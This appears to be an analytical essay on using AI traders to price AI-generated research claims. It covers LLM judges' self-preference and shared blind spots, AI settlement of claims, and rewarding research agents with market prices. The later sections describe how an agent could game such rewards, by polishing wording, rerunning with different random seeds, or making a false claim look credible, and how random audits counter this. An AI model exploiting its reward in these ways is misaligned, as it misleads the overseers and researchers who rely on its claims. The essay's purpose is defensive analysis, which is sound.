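Most of the 17 claims counted as verified, so 0.25 is too easy to beat. The article's calibration table shows 13 verified claims, but it covers 18 claims, one more than Takagi scored. If the table counts one claim twice, then 12 or 13 of the 17 were verified. A forecaster who gave every claim that rate as its probability would have scored 0.21 or 0.18, so the personas' average was better by at most 0.03.

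A single label could account for almost all of that. The personas' worst miss was the claim about the fragile finding, which counted as verified although they gave it an average probability of 0.28. If it had counted as false, the Brier score would have been 0.15.

Takagi treats this miss as a success, arguing that a claim is probably a novel discovery if the market expects it to fail and it turns out to be true. Takagi's proposed workflow sends such claims on to deeper investigation. But a low price alone can't identify discoveries, because someone has to verify a claim to find out whether the market was wrong about it.

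BaseRate (0.145), the Methodologist (0.163) and the Domain Expert (0.166) each scored better than the average of all five personas. The article states that every persona beat 0.25, but the Skeptic scored 0.289. Takagi expects that the Skeptic would lose its money and influence in a market with real stakes. That would be an improvement only if the Skeptic was wrong, and the trial included no independent check of whether it was.

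### Where the right answers came from

Some of the outcomes came from the research agent itself. If a claim was still "active", Takagi counted it as true when the agent's own confidence was at least 0.7 and as false when it was below 0.5. Takagi acknowledges the "subtle circularity" of this. The article also doesn't mention any check from outside the agent on the other statuses.

*When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, an essay on evaluating search systems, illustrates this kind of error with a joke in which the evaluators define the relevant documents as the top 20 results from BM25, an old keyword-ranking method. BM25 then gets a perfect score because it is graded against its own results.

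The agent's confidence was a particularly poor standard for scoring the forecasters. In the same month, Takagi's *Your AI Scientist Is Lying to Itself* reported an automatic audit of the same 35 claims, which found that 8 of the 10 from the third run combined high confidence with little evidence. One had a confidence of 0.98 based on a single piece of evidence. Another claim, from the second run, was still active at 0.60 although two of its three pieces of evidence contradicted it. The five personas had all agreed that the 0.98 claim was probably right. It may well be, since Takagi describes it as one of the trivial cases, but a forecaster who doubted it would have lost points without anyone checking whether it was true. The Skeptic's poor score could partly reflect justified doubts.

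The personas may also have seen the answers. Takagi writes that each one "independently read the full claim YAML", a text file that includes the agent's confidence in the claim and the claim's status, and doesn't mention removing those two fields. If they stayed in, a persona could read the word "verified" beside the claim it was forecasting. Agreement on the 0.98 claim is what one would expect if the personas could see the number, but they gave only 0.28 to the claim about the fragile finding, which the agent had put at 0.78. Repeating the trial without the two fields would settle this for another 50 cents.

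### A real market on the same claims

In *When Markets Fail to Beat Intuition*, Takagi also ran the 35 claims through a market with real trading rules, using an LMSR with b = 8. The traders were two simple programs, one biased towards the claims and one against them. Both saw the same evidence, three pieces at a time. The correct answer for each claim was a quality score calculated from its status and the amount, balance and grade of its evidence.

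The final prices ranked the claims worse than the agent's raw confidence did. On Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and about 0 when they are unrelated, the market scored 0.24 and the agent's confidence scored 0.44. Takagi concludes that a market needs a minimum diversity of traders, perhaps five with independent information, and cites the five-persona trial as support. But the two experiments used different answer keys and measures, and the five personas all read the same files.

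The traders' budgets might also explain the result. Each trader had 100 tokens for 35 claims, or less than 3 per claim, and got nothing back until the end. With b = 8, moving a price from 0.50 to 0.70 costs about 4 tokens. So even if both traders had been certain that the claims were true, they could not have afforded to move many prices far from 0.50.

Neither experiment can show whether AI traders price an AI researcher's claims well. They are more useful to illustrate two general problems, self-preference and shared blind spots. Both problems could make a price too high when the same model writes a claim and trades on it, but they cause different kinds of harm.

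### Self-preference

Researchers noticed in 2023 that language models acting as judges tended to favour their own answers. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng asked whether models do this because they recognise their own writing. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then showed each model pairs of summaries and asked which was better.

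The study's test for self-preference didn't require knowing which summary was better. If GPT-4 gives its own summary a 70% chance of being better than GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 gives its own a 60% chance of being better than GPT-4's, the two add up to more than 100%, so at least one model is overrating its own summary. Every pair of models had a total above 100%. When asked which summary it had written, GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time, and the other two models were right more than half the time.

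Panickssery and colleagues then trained versions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to be better or worse at recognising their own summaries. The better a version was at this, the more strongly it preferred its own summaries. The researchers caution that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference, but a simpler test also suggests that it does. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labelled with their own name, even when the label was false.

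Author labels matter in other tasks too. In *Do LLMs have opinions about other LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, three AI reviewers decided whether to accept a piece of code or test it first. Only the name of the model said to have written the code changed. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was more suspicious when any author was named than when none was, but among the named authors it was least suspicious of OpenAI's models. A market operator can prevent this by hiding the writer's name. Hiding the writer's style is harder, though a trader who prices one claim at a time has less evidence of who wrote it than a judge comparing two texts. When Panickssery and colleagues showed models single summaries, only GPT-4 could still recognise its own with any accuracy.

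#### AI reviewers and AI-written papers

Peer review at machine-learning conferences is the closest large-scale equivalent to pricing research claims. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three conferences and used word frequencies to estimate how much of each text a language model had written. At one conference, AI-assisted reviews scored ordinary papers 0.25 points higher than human reviews did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. The 0.38-point difference looks like favouritism.

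The difference disappeared once Sharma and colleagues controlled for paper quality. AI-assisted reviews scored weak papers generously whether or not AI had helped write them, and AI-assisted papers were more often weak. Suppose such reviews add 0.7 points to a weak paper and 0.1 to a strong one. If 80% of AI-assisted papers are weak and 30% of the others are, the average bonus is 0.58 for AI-assisted papers and 0.28 for the others, even with no favouritism.

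That is reassuring about self-preference, but the study has no way to identify which model wrote which text, so it doesn't directly test whether a model favours its own. The study also found a problem for pricing. When a model wrote the whole review, the ratings fell in too narrow a range to separate good papers from weak ones. The bot-only replication market had the same problem.

*LLM-REVal* (2025) simulated a review process and got a different result. AI reviewers scored AI-written papers above human-written ones, across several reviewer models. The researchers then took the 15 pairs of papers with matching keywords and the largest score gaps, and asked people to choose between the papers in each pair. People did not share the AI reviewers' preference, choosing the human-written paper in 56.7% of cases and the AI-written one in 33.3%. This probably means 17 judgements against 10, which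 could easily be chance, and the AI reviewers were most likely to be wrong on pairs with the most extreme scores.

Models may show little preference for their own claims when the claims are short and checkable. The models that forecast machine-learning experiments were hardly more optimistic about their own ideas than about other models' ideas. Style can influence a judge more in finished papers, and the evidence on self-preference there conflicts.

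### Shared blind spots

A trader may also overprice a claim because it makes the same mistake as the writer, even if it doesn't prefer the writer's style. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using maths, general knowledge and programming questions with known answers. Each of 11 models compared its own answer with another model's, and the researchers looked at the cases where only one answer was right.

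The models' preference for their own answers was usually justified. When the strongest model, Qwen2.5-72B, chose its own answer to a maths problem, that answer was right about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time (73% on general knowledge). Both figures can be true because the model was rarely wrong when a weaker rival was right. Stronger models made fewer mistakes but defended them more often. Writing out their reasoning before giving a verdict reduced the problem for all the models. These models are now several generations old.

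Chen and colleagues call this harmful self-preference, but much of it may not depend on who wrote the answer. A model that misreads a problem when solving it will probably misread it again when judging, and would then accept the same wrong answer from anyone. Testing this requires showing the judge another model's text with the same mistake. If the judge accepts that too, it is failing to recognize the mistake, and disguising the author won't help.

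An operator can correct one of these problems much more easily than the other. Suppose an AI writer makes 20 claims, 12 sound and 8 flawed, and three traders price them.

| Trader | Price of sound claims | Price of flawed claims | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| With self-preference | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| With a shared blind spot | 0.80 | 0.30 for four, 0.80 for four | 0.17 |

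The second trader's self-preference damages calibration by adding 0.10 to every price, so the operator can subtract 0.10 and recover the neutral prices. The third trader's shared blind spot damages discrimination, because it gives the same price to sound claims and to the flawed claims it misses. No adjustment to its prices can separate the two groups, and the best possible rescaling only lowers its Brier score to 0.15.

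An operator can look for both problems by having two models, A and B, price each other's claims and their own. Suppose A prices its own claims at 0.72 on average and B's at 0.60, while B prices A's at 0.62 and its own at 0.66. A is 0.10 higher than B on A's claims and 0.06 lower on B's, so each model is about 0.08 more generous to its own claims than to the other's. The operator can make this comparison before any claims settle. A third model could then rewrite the claims in a uniform style without changing their content. If the gap closes, the models were responding to style. If it stays, each model is probably either repeating the errors it made in its own claims or understanding those claims better than the other model does, and the operator needs settled claims to tell which.

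An operator who measures the effective number of forecasters only on human-written claims would miss a blind spot that the forecasters share with the AI researcher, because it appears only in the researcher's own claims.

### When AI also settles the market

Losses on settled claims are meant to expose traders that make the same mistake as the AI researcher. But replications are slow and the researcher can make dozens of claims in a run, so an operator will be tempted to let a third AI system decide which claims are correct.

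The best evidence on what such a system could do comes from *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, which tested reproduction, not replication. Reproduction means reanalysing the original data to see whether it gives the published result. For each of 180 SCORE studies, Claude Opus 4.7 received the paper, the data and one claim, but not the original analysis code. It wrote and ran its own analysis five times per study, at no more than $5 a run.

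The model produced no usable effect size for 11 studies. In 80% of the other 169, it reached the same conclusion as the original paper. Its effect size was within 0.05 standard deviations of the published one in 24% of the studies and within 0.20 in 50%. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 reached the original conclusion about as often. People had already reanalysed 82 of the studies, and for these the comparison was:

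| | Claude Opus 4.7 | Human analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Same conclusion as the original | 95% | 83% |
| Effect size within 0.05 SD | 40% | 28% |
| Effect size within 0.20 SD | 65% | 66% |

The 95% score measures agreement with the papers, and some papers are wrong, so it doesn't show that the model was a better checker than the people. Suppose 15% of the published conclusions did not follow from the data. A perfect checker would agree with 85% of the papers, and a checker that agreed with 95% would have accepted at least two-thirds of the unsupported conclusions. The researchers don't claim that the model is superior, and they note that the human analysts were free to choose their own methods, while the model may have followed the paper more closely.

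Other results support this caution. Across the 82 studies, the model's effect sizes correlated at 0.46 with the published ones but only 0.11 with the human analysts'. Removing the methods section, or everything except the abstract, barely changed how often the model recovered the published effect size. The researchers suggest that the claim and the structure of the data were enough to guide the analysis. Exposure to the papers in training could also have helped, though the model's answers showed no sign of direct copying.

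A successful reproduction shows that the result follows from the data under a reasonable analysis, which rules out many coding errors and misreported numbers. It can't show that the effect would appear in new data. If a market settled on machine reproduction, AI traders would learn to forecast whether another model agrees with the paper. That market would also pay out on far more claims than one that settled on replication, since only about 55% of the claims replicated in SCORE, though the exact gap is uncertain because the two sets of studies are different.

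Machine checking therefore works better as a reason to reject than to accept. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* similarly distinguishes filtering for integrity, such as checking for fake citations or results that don't reproduce, from judging scientific quality by signals a machine can detect. An operator could settle a contract at 0 if several independent reproductions fail and a person confirms the failure, but leave it open if the reproductions succeed.

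#### Three roles with the same blind spot

Suppose an AI writer makes 1,000 claims and 200 are flawed. If the trader and the settling system each miss 30% of the flaws independently, the trader gives a high price to 60 flawed claims, and 18 of those pass settlement. Now suppose all three systems run on the same model, the trader misses 60% of the flaws, and the settling system misses 90% of the ones the trader missed. The trader then gives a high price to 120 flawed claims, and the market pays out on 108 of them.

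Those 108 claims would improve the market's Brier score because the market and settlement made the same errors. A trader who spotted a flaw that settlement missed would also lose money. If she moves the price of a flawed claim from 0.90 to 0.30 in a market with b = 100, she gains 195 when settlement finds the flaw and loses 110 when it doesn't. After a few such losses she would stop trading, and the market would lose its only correct trader. Takagi's Skeptic may have been in that position.

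### Remedies and their limits

#### Formal proof

A proof checker such as Lean follows fixed rules, so it doesn't share a language model's blind spots. It is the strongest available way to settle a mathematical claim, provided that someone other than the model that wrote the code confirms that it matches the claim. But most research claims are about measurements of the world, which a proof can't establish.

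#### Data the models have not seen

An operator can withhold part of a dataset from the writing agent and test the agent's claims on that part. This catches most lucky findings. If an agent tests 200 effects that don't exist, about five will reach p < 0.05 in the predicted direction by chance, and each of those has only a 2.5% chance of doing so again on the withheld data.

However, the reserved data will have the same defects as the rest. If the codebook swaps the labels for the walkers and the people who sat still, the word-list effect will be backwards in both parts. New data collected by another team are a better test because they also expose biased samples and faulty measurements. In the reproduction study, the model recovered published effect sizes less often when it used data from a replication instead of the original data. But new data are expensive when the experiment needs people.

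#### Models from another developer

Using different developers' models to write, price and settle claims would remove self-preference in the narrow sense and some of the shared errors, but not all of them, as Kohli's test of leading models showed. One reason, according to *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, is that judges from different model families still learn from much of the same text.

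That essay's second objection is that a developer can build into a system anything that an evaluator uses. If a rival company's model would catch half of the flawed claims, the writer's developer can run that model first and withdraw the claims it rejects. The rival model then accepts every flawed claim that reaches the market, so the operator no longer learns anything new from its approval. Training the writer on the market's prices would have a similar effect. Keeping the settling model's identity secret helps only if the writer has no access to a similar model.

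An operator can measure how well these remedies work by having human researchers replicate or check a random sample of the claims that AI has settled. If they overturn 10 of 100, the true error rate is probably between about 5% and 17%. The sample has to be random so that traders can't guess which claims people will check.

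## Rewarding a research-generating AI with the market price

An AI researcher that writes claims for a market could also learn from the claims' prices. Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several outputs, a program gives each one a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Ideally, an AI researcher's reward would depend on whether its claim holds up, but a replication can take years. AI traders could price the claim within minutes, so a developer could use the price as the reward.

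Nobody appears to have trained a research-generating AI with market prices as the reward. The nearest proposal is in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), a study in which people carried out research ideas from humans and language models. It suggests training a model to predict how ideas will turn out and using its predictions as the reward for generating ideas. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes market prices as a reward for training forecasters. Those forecasters can't change the price they are trying to match, but a research agent writes the text that traders read, so it could learn to raise the price without improving the claim.

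### Choosing which ideas to run

Research agents already use predictions in a more limited way. An agent can write a machine-learning program in minutes, but running it may take hours. Some developers therefore have a language model compare several programs and run only the one it judges most promising.

Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, tested this at Meta on 20 machine-learning tasks, with ten attempts per task, each given 24 hours on one graphics processor. At each step the agent wrote 15 candidate programs, and a language model picked one in a knockout tournament. The agent scored 0.711 on average, compared with 0.684 when it picked at random. A score of 1 equals the best public result when the benchmark came out. An agent that could run all 15 candidates without using up any of its 24 hours and keep the best would have scored 0.748. Picking with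 the model achieved about 42% of that possible gain over random picking, and the improvement was only just statistically significant.

Short experiments helped more than combining several models' votes. Foster and colleagues also had models judge which program in each of 1,000 pairs from earlier runs had led to the higher score. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each chose correctly 65% to 67% of the time, and a majority vote of the three was right 68% of the time. A model that could run pilot experiments for five minutes before choosing was right 79% of the time. In the full test, pilots raised the agent's score to 0.729. AI traders who only read a claim are judging without experiments, as the three voting models did.

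In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a prediction accuracy of 61.5% on 18,438 pairs of programs. Bansal and colleagues give a formula for how much predictions help in choosing among many ideas, depending on their accuracy. If predictions and results follow a normal distribution, the idea a model ranks first yields, on average, a fraction √R² of the gain from the best idea. In their experiments, this fraction was 70% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 36% for Kimi K3.

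These figures may not hold as an agent keeps working. *Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) used public logs of agents that repeatedly changed a program and kept the changes that improved it. Language models picked the better of two proposed changes before seeing any results, and abstained if their answer depended on which change was shown first. Early in a run, they were right on 82.8% of the pairs they decided, but only on 56.9% once the agent had made three or more successful changes. Yet they abstained less often later on, deciding 85% of the later pairs compared with 76% of the early ones.

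Showing the models a few similar past attempts, with their results, restored their accuracy on later pairs to 83.5%. A market could therefore price an AI researcher's first claims well and the later ones badly, so AI traders would need to see how the earlier claims turned out. But this only works if results arrive during the run, and replication results rarely do.

In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) decide separately when to trust a prediction. They trained a small model on about 497,000 logged program runs to predict what a program will print, including its errors and its score. Its predictions matched the real output for 77.9% of 1,700 new programs, compared with 41.1% for the better of two much larger models without this training. The new programs were for the same 17 tasks as the training data, so the model might do worse on unfamiliar tasks. An agent using the model acts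 on confident predictions and runs the program when confidence is low. It also runs any program predicted to beat the best score so far, regardless of confidence.

### Training on a model's judgement

If a developer uses predictions as a reward, and not only to choose among ideas, a bad prediction changes what the agent writes next as well as wasting one run.

Several groups have trained research agents on a model's judgement of their work. *CycleResearcher* (2024) trained a paper-writing model on scores from an automated reviewer, which was itself trained to imitate human review scores. To check whether the writer had only learned what that reviewer scores highly, the researchers trained a second reviewer on separate data, and its average score for the papers was only 0.14 lower. This small difference doesn't rule out the problem, because the second reviewer also learned from human peer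 reviews and may reward the same superficial features.

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) trained a model to write research plans, using a frozen copy of the original model as the grader. The grader had a checklist drawn from a published paper, and the model writing the plan couldn't see the checklist. Experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of research goals. A grader with the same blind spots as the writer can evidently still improve it if the grader has information the writer lacks.

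Other groups reward popularity. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) trained an idea generator with rewards from a model that predicts citations. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) used feedback from the research community to train both a judge of ideas and a generator. A false claim can attract many citations, so neither reward measures whether a claim is true, which is what a research-claim market is meant to estimate.

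Developers can also train the traders by reinforcement learning, as with the OpenAI model whose training on forecasting questions made it a useful addition to a team. The simplest reward is accuracy on settled questions. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) also uses market prices, as the best stand-in for unknown true probabilities. But *Advancing Event Forecasting* warns that a forecaster trained only on prices will struggle to beat the market, and recommends using outcomes as well. It describes an earlier method that counts any forecast between 60% and 75% as correct if the price was 60% and the event happened. Training AI traders on the prices of other AI traders would also pass on the errors those traders share.

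#### The closest working system

Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, trained research agents to write programs for past Kaggle competitions and rewarded each program by its percentile on the competition's leaderboard. Running every program made training slow, so the researchers used a frozen copy of the agents' base model to predict most of the scores.

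The table shows the average leaderboard percentiles of the larger of the two agents, which has 9 billion parameters, on tasks it had not trained on.

| Source of the reward | GPU-hours | 14 competitions | 60 data-science tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 9.6 | 23.9 |
| Running every program | 1,174 | 18.8 | 31.2 |
| Predictions only | 330 | 16.1 | 28.0 |
| Predictions plus about 10% real runs, uncorrected | – | 16.8 | 29.5 |
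| Predictions plus about 10% real runs, corrected | 349 | 21.6 | 32.8 |

Training on predictions alone achieved 71% of the gain from real runs on the competitions and 56% on the other tasks. The real runs made the biggest difference when Yang and colleagues used them to correct the predictions. They fitted a curve that maps predicted scores to real ones, updated it as new results came in, and applied it to every prediction. They also gave the real runs more weight when the predictions were noisy.

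The method compares each program with seven other attempts at the same task, so an error that raises all eight predictions equally has no effect. If prices were the reward, a self-preference that raised every price equally would be harmless, but a shared blind spot would still distort training.

Yang and colleagues prove that their correction removes the bias in the long run, but the proof assumes that the average prediction depends only on a program's true score. An agent that learned a trick for inflating predictions would break this assumption, because two equally good programs would get different predictions if only one used the trick. In the experiment, the researchers could also get any program's true score within 20 minutes by running it.

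### Goodhart's law in three steps

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming at it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant of four ways this can happen. The simplest is statistical and occurs even if nobody tries to exploit the measure.

#### Selecting overpriced claims

As a hypothetical example, suppose a research agent writes 100 claims and the developer keeps the one that traders rate highest. The claims' true quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. (This scale is unbounded, and a market would convert it into a price between 0 and 1.) Ten traders each estimate a claim's quality with an error of variance 1, and the market averages their estimates.

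If the traders' errors have a correlation of ρ, the error of their average has variance v = (1 + 9ρ)/10. The best-looking of 100 claims then has an apparent quality of about 2.51·√(1 + v), because the highest of 100 normal draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. A share 1/(1 + v) of that apparent quality is real, and the rest is overpricing.

| Correlation between traders' errors | Apparent quality of the chosen claim | True quality | Overpricing |
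|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

Claims in the pool are priced correctly on average, but the chosen claim is overpriced because a high price can come from high quality or from an upward error, and picking the highest price favours both. With a correlation of 0.7 between traders' errors, using 1,000 traders instead of ten would reduce the overpricing only from 1.39 to 1.35.

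Choosing from more claims makes the overpricing worse. With 1,000 claims and a correlation of 0.7, it rises from 1.4 to 1.8. But the true quality of the chosen claim also rises, from 1.9 to 2.5, so choosing the highest-priced claim is always the best strategy in this example. The harm comes from treating its price as an accurate measure of its quality. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) notes that spreading the search over several generations of claims need not reduce the problem, because it depends on the total number of claims evaluated.

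#### Learning what traders overprice

Reinforcement learning gives the agent many chances to find out which features raise the price. Suppose prices vary between claims with a standard deviation of 0.20 and confident wording adds 0.05 to a price. Comparing 250 claims with confident wording to 250 without it would reliably detect this effect. Yang and colleagues' agents made 64 attempts per training step, so they would produce 500 claims in eight steps. Training favours whatever tends to come with higher rewards, so the agent doesn't have to run such a comparison deliberately.

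Such features exist. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that a single rewrite by a language model is enough to raise the scores that AI reviewers give a paper. Others look more like research. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* points out that if the evaluator accepts a score from one run of a program, an agent can rerun the program with different random starting values and report the best result.

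#### Producing those features

Once training has favoured a feature that raises the price without making the claim more likely to be true, the agent spends effort on it that could have gone into research. Suppose a claim starts with a 0.50 probability of being true and a price of 0.50, and the agent has ten hours of computing time to improve it. Each hour of further experiments adds 0.02 to both the probability and the price, while each hour of polishing the text adds 0.04 to the price alone. An agent trained on the price will learn to polish, because ten hours of polishing would raise the price to 0.90 and leave the probability at 0.50, while ten hours of experiments would raise both to 0.70.

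*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) argues that a reward tends to replace the real goal when an agent can learn to satisfy the reward and doing so takes less work than achieving the goal. A reward based on the market price of a research claim probably meets both conditions, since rewriting an abstract takes less work than running a better experiment.

### Experiments on over-optimised rewards

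In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens when a model is optimised harder for an imperfect reward. They trained language models against a learned reward model and used a second, "gold" reward model as the true standard. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the learned score kept rising while the gold score peaked and then fell. The gold model only stood in for human judgement, so applying the result to real goals requires a further assumption.

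This failure is worse than the overpricing in the 100-claim example, where true quality kept rising, because a developer who watched only the price would see steady progress while the claims got worse.

No published experiment appears to have shown the same rise and fall in a research agent. Yang and colleagues' agents improved less when trained on predicted rewards than on real ones, but still ended well above where they started. The training penalised moving too far from the original model's behaviour, which limits how far an agent can exploit its reward. Their tasks also left less room for exploitation than a written claim would, because the judge was given a program and had to predict a number.

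Rewriting the judge's instructions may not help much. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports six rounds of revisions to a judge's instructions. Four rounds of changes to the judging criteria achieved nothing, and the only gain came from fixing the order in which the judge wrote its output. The paper recommends that a failed mechanical check always overrule a model's approval.

### Defences

#### Paying only at settlement

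The developer could ignore the price and reward the agent only when a replication succeeds. Polishing would then be worthless, but the agent would learn much more slowly. Suppose the operator replicates a random 4% of claims, the share that SCORE planned to replicate, and gives a reward of 25 for each success and nothing otherwise. A claim with a 50% chance of being true gets an average reward of 0.50, the same as if the operator checked every claim and gave a reward of 1 for each success. But the variance of the reward is 49 times as large, so the agent needs roughly 49 times as many claims to learn the same thing. The results will also probably arrive after the developer has moved on to a newer model.

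Giving every success the same reward also encourages obvious claims. A better rule would reward a true claim more if its opening price was low, but then the agent gains by making a true claim look doubtful at first.

#### Scoring random audits

The operator can combine the price with the audits. If it checks a fraction π of claims at random, the reward is the price p for a claim that it doesn't check, and

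p + (outcome − p)/π

for a claim that it does, where the outcome is 1 or 0. On average this equals the claim's chance of being true, however wrong the price is. Take the polished claim, with a price of 0.90, a 50% chance of being true and π = 0.04. It earns 0.90 when nobody checks it, 3.40 when a check succeeds and −21.60 when a check fails, and the average is 0.50. Polishing gains the agent nothing, and extra experiments do.

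The price makes learning faster. When a claim's price and its chance of being true are both 0.50, the reward's variance is 25 times what it would be if every claim were checked, compared with 49 times without the price. That variance is still high, and rare large penalties can make training unstable. Raising π to 0.10, about the share of real runs that Yang and colleagues used, would cut the factor from 25 to 10, but ten replications per hundred claims would be very expensive outside fields such as machine learning.

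The audits have to cover low-priced claims too. *rTaste* (2026) had agents rank five small experiments, and a separate program then attempted all five. Testing every idea in this way reveals good ones that the ranking would have discarded. Ko and colleagues' rule of always checking a new best prediction also helps, because selection makes overpricing most likely there. The operator can check high-priced claims more often without biasing the average if it sets the probability of checking each claim in advance and uses that probability as π.

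The operator could also ask the agent for its own probability and score it on audited claims. For a claim with a 50% chance of being true, reporting an honest 0.50 gives an expected squared error of 0.25, while reporting 0.90 gives 0.41. This rewards honesty about confidence but doesn't measure whether the claim was worth making, so the agent could score almost perfectly with trivial claims. Rewarding the agent for beating the market's forecast would be worse. The agent could write a false claim that traders price at 0.90, state a probability of 0.10 and be rewarded for fooling them.

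#### Letting sceptics bet against overpriced claims

A market already lets a sceptic profit by correcting an overpriced claim. Suppose a claim is priced at 0.90 but has a 0.30 chance of being true. With the liquidity parameter b set to 100 dollars, a sceptic who pushes the price down to 0.30 expects to gain about 103 dollars if the claim is certain to settle. If only 4% of claims settle and the operator returns the stakes on the rest, the expected gain is about 4 dollars, too little to pay anyone to read the paper.

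The developer would also have to delay the reward until sceptics had traded, which would lose some of the speed that made prices attractive. Training can produce thousands of claims, too many for people to read, so nearly all the sceptics would be AI traders, and they would miss the errors they have in common. The operator could let a sceptic pay a deposit to force a replication, which would make the best bets worth placing, but only when the expected winnings exceed the deposit.

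#### Hiding the traders from the agent

An agent that can't query the traders can't test drafts on them. But keeping the traders secret doesn't prevent selection, which needs no knowledge of them, and the rewards still show what the traders like. In the example of confident wording, the agent needed about 500 prices and no information about who set them.

A better use of hidden traders is to hold some back from the reward. *CycleResearcher* did this with its second reviewer, and Kale and colleagues tested their idea generator with a separate procedure that compared new ideas with past ones. If the prices of the agent's claims keep rising among the traders who set the reward but not among those held back, the agent is exploiting the first group. The test cannot detect this if both groups share a blind spot, because their prices then rise together.

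#### Retraining the traders on settled claims

Traders can also learn from their mistakes. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) derives a judge's criteria from examples with known outcomes and argues that this keeps the judge from drifting towards rewarding fluent text. Yang and colleagues' updated curve is a simpler version of the same idea.

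The amount of data is again the main limit. Yang and colleagues waited for 200 real results before applying their first correction. If 4% of claims settle, getting 200 results would take 5,000 claims, and by then the agent may have stopped using the features the traders learned about. A curve can't separate a polished weak claim from a sound one at the same price, so traders have to learn from the claims themselves, which takes far more examples. Ji and Ding's approach of showing a judge similar past attempts may need fewer examples, but there would be no similar attempts to show for a new kind of flaw.

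#### Claims that nobody will check

Every defence that relies on settlement fails for claims that nobody can check, such as an explanation of one past recession, because the probability of an audit, π, is zero and the correction doesn't exist. *ANTE* (2026) has a similar gap in programming. It has a coding agent predict the result of each action, but can score only the predictions for actions that run a test. Good results on those predictions don't prove that the others are accurate.

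If an operator rewards uncheckable claims at the market price and checkable claims by audit, the agent has an incentive to switch to uncheckable ones. A sound, checkable claim with a 70% chance of being true earns 0.70 on average, while an uncheckable claim polished until its price reaches 0.90 earns 0.90. Giving no reward for uncheckable claims removes that incentive, but the agent then stops making them, including the important ones. A small fixed reward would keep some coming without rewarding polish, but it would give the agent no reason to make them good, so people would have to judge each one.
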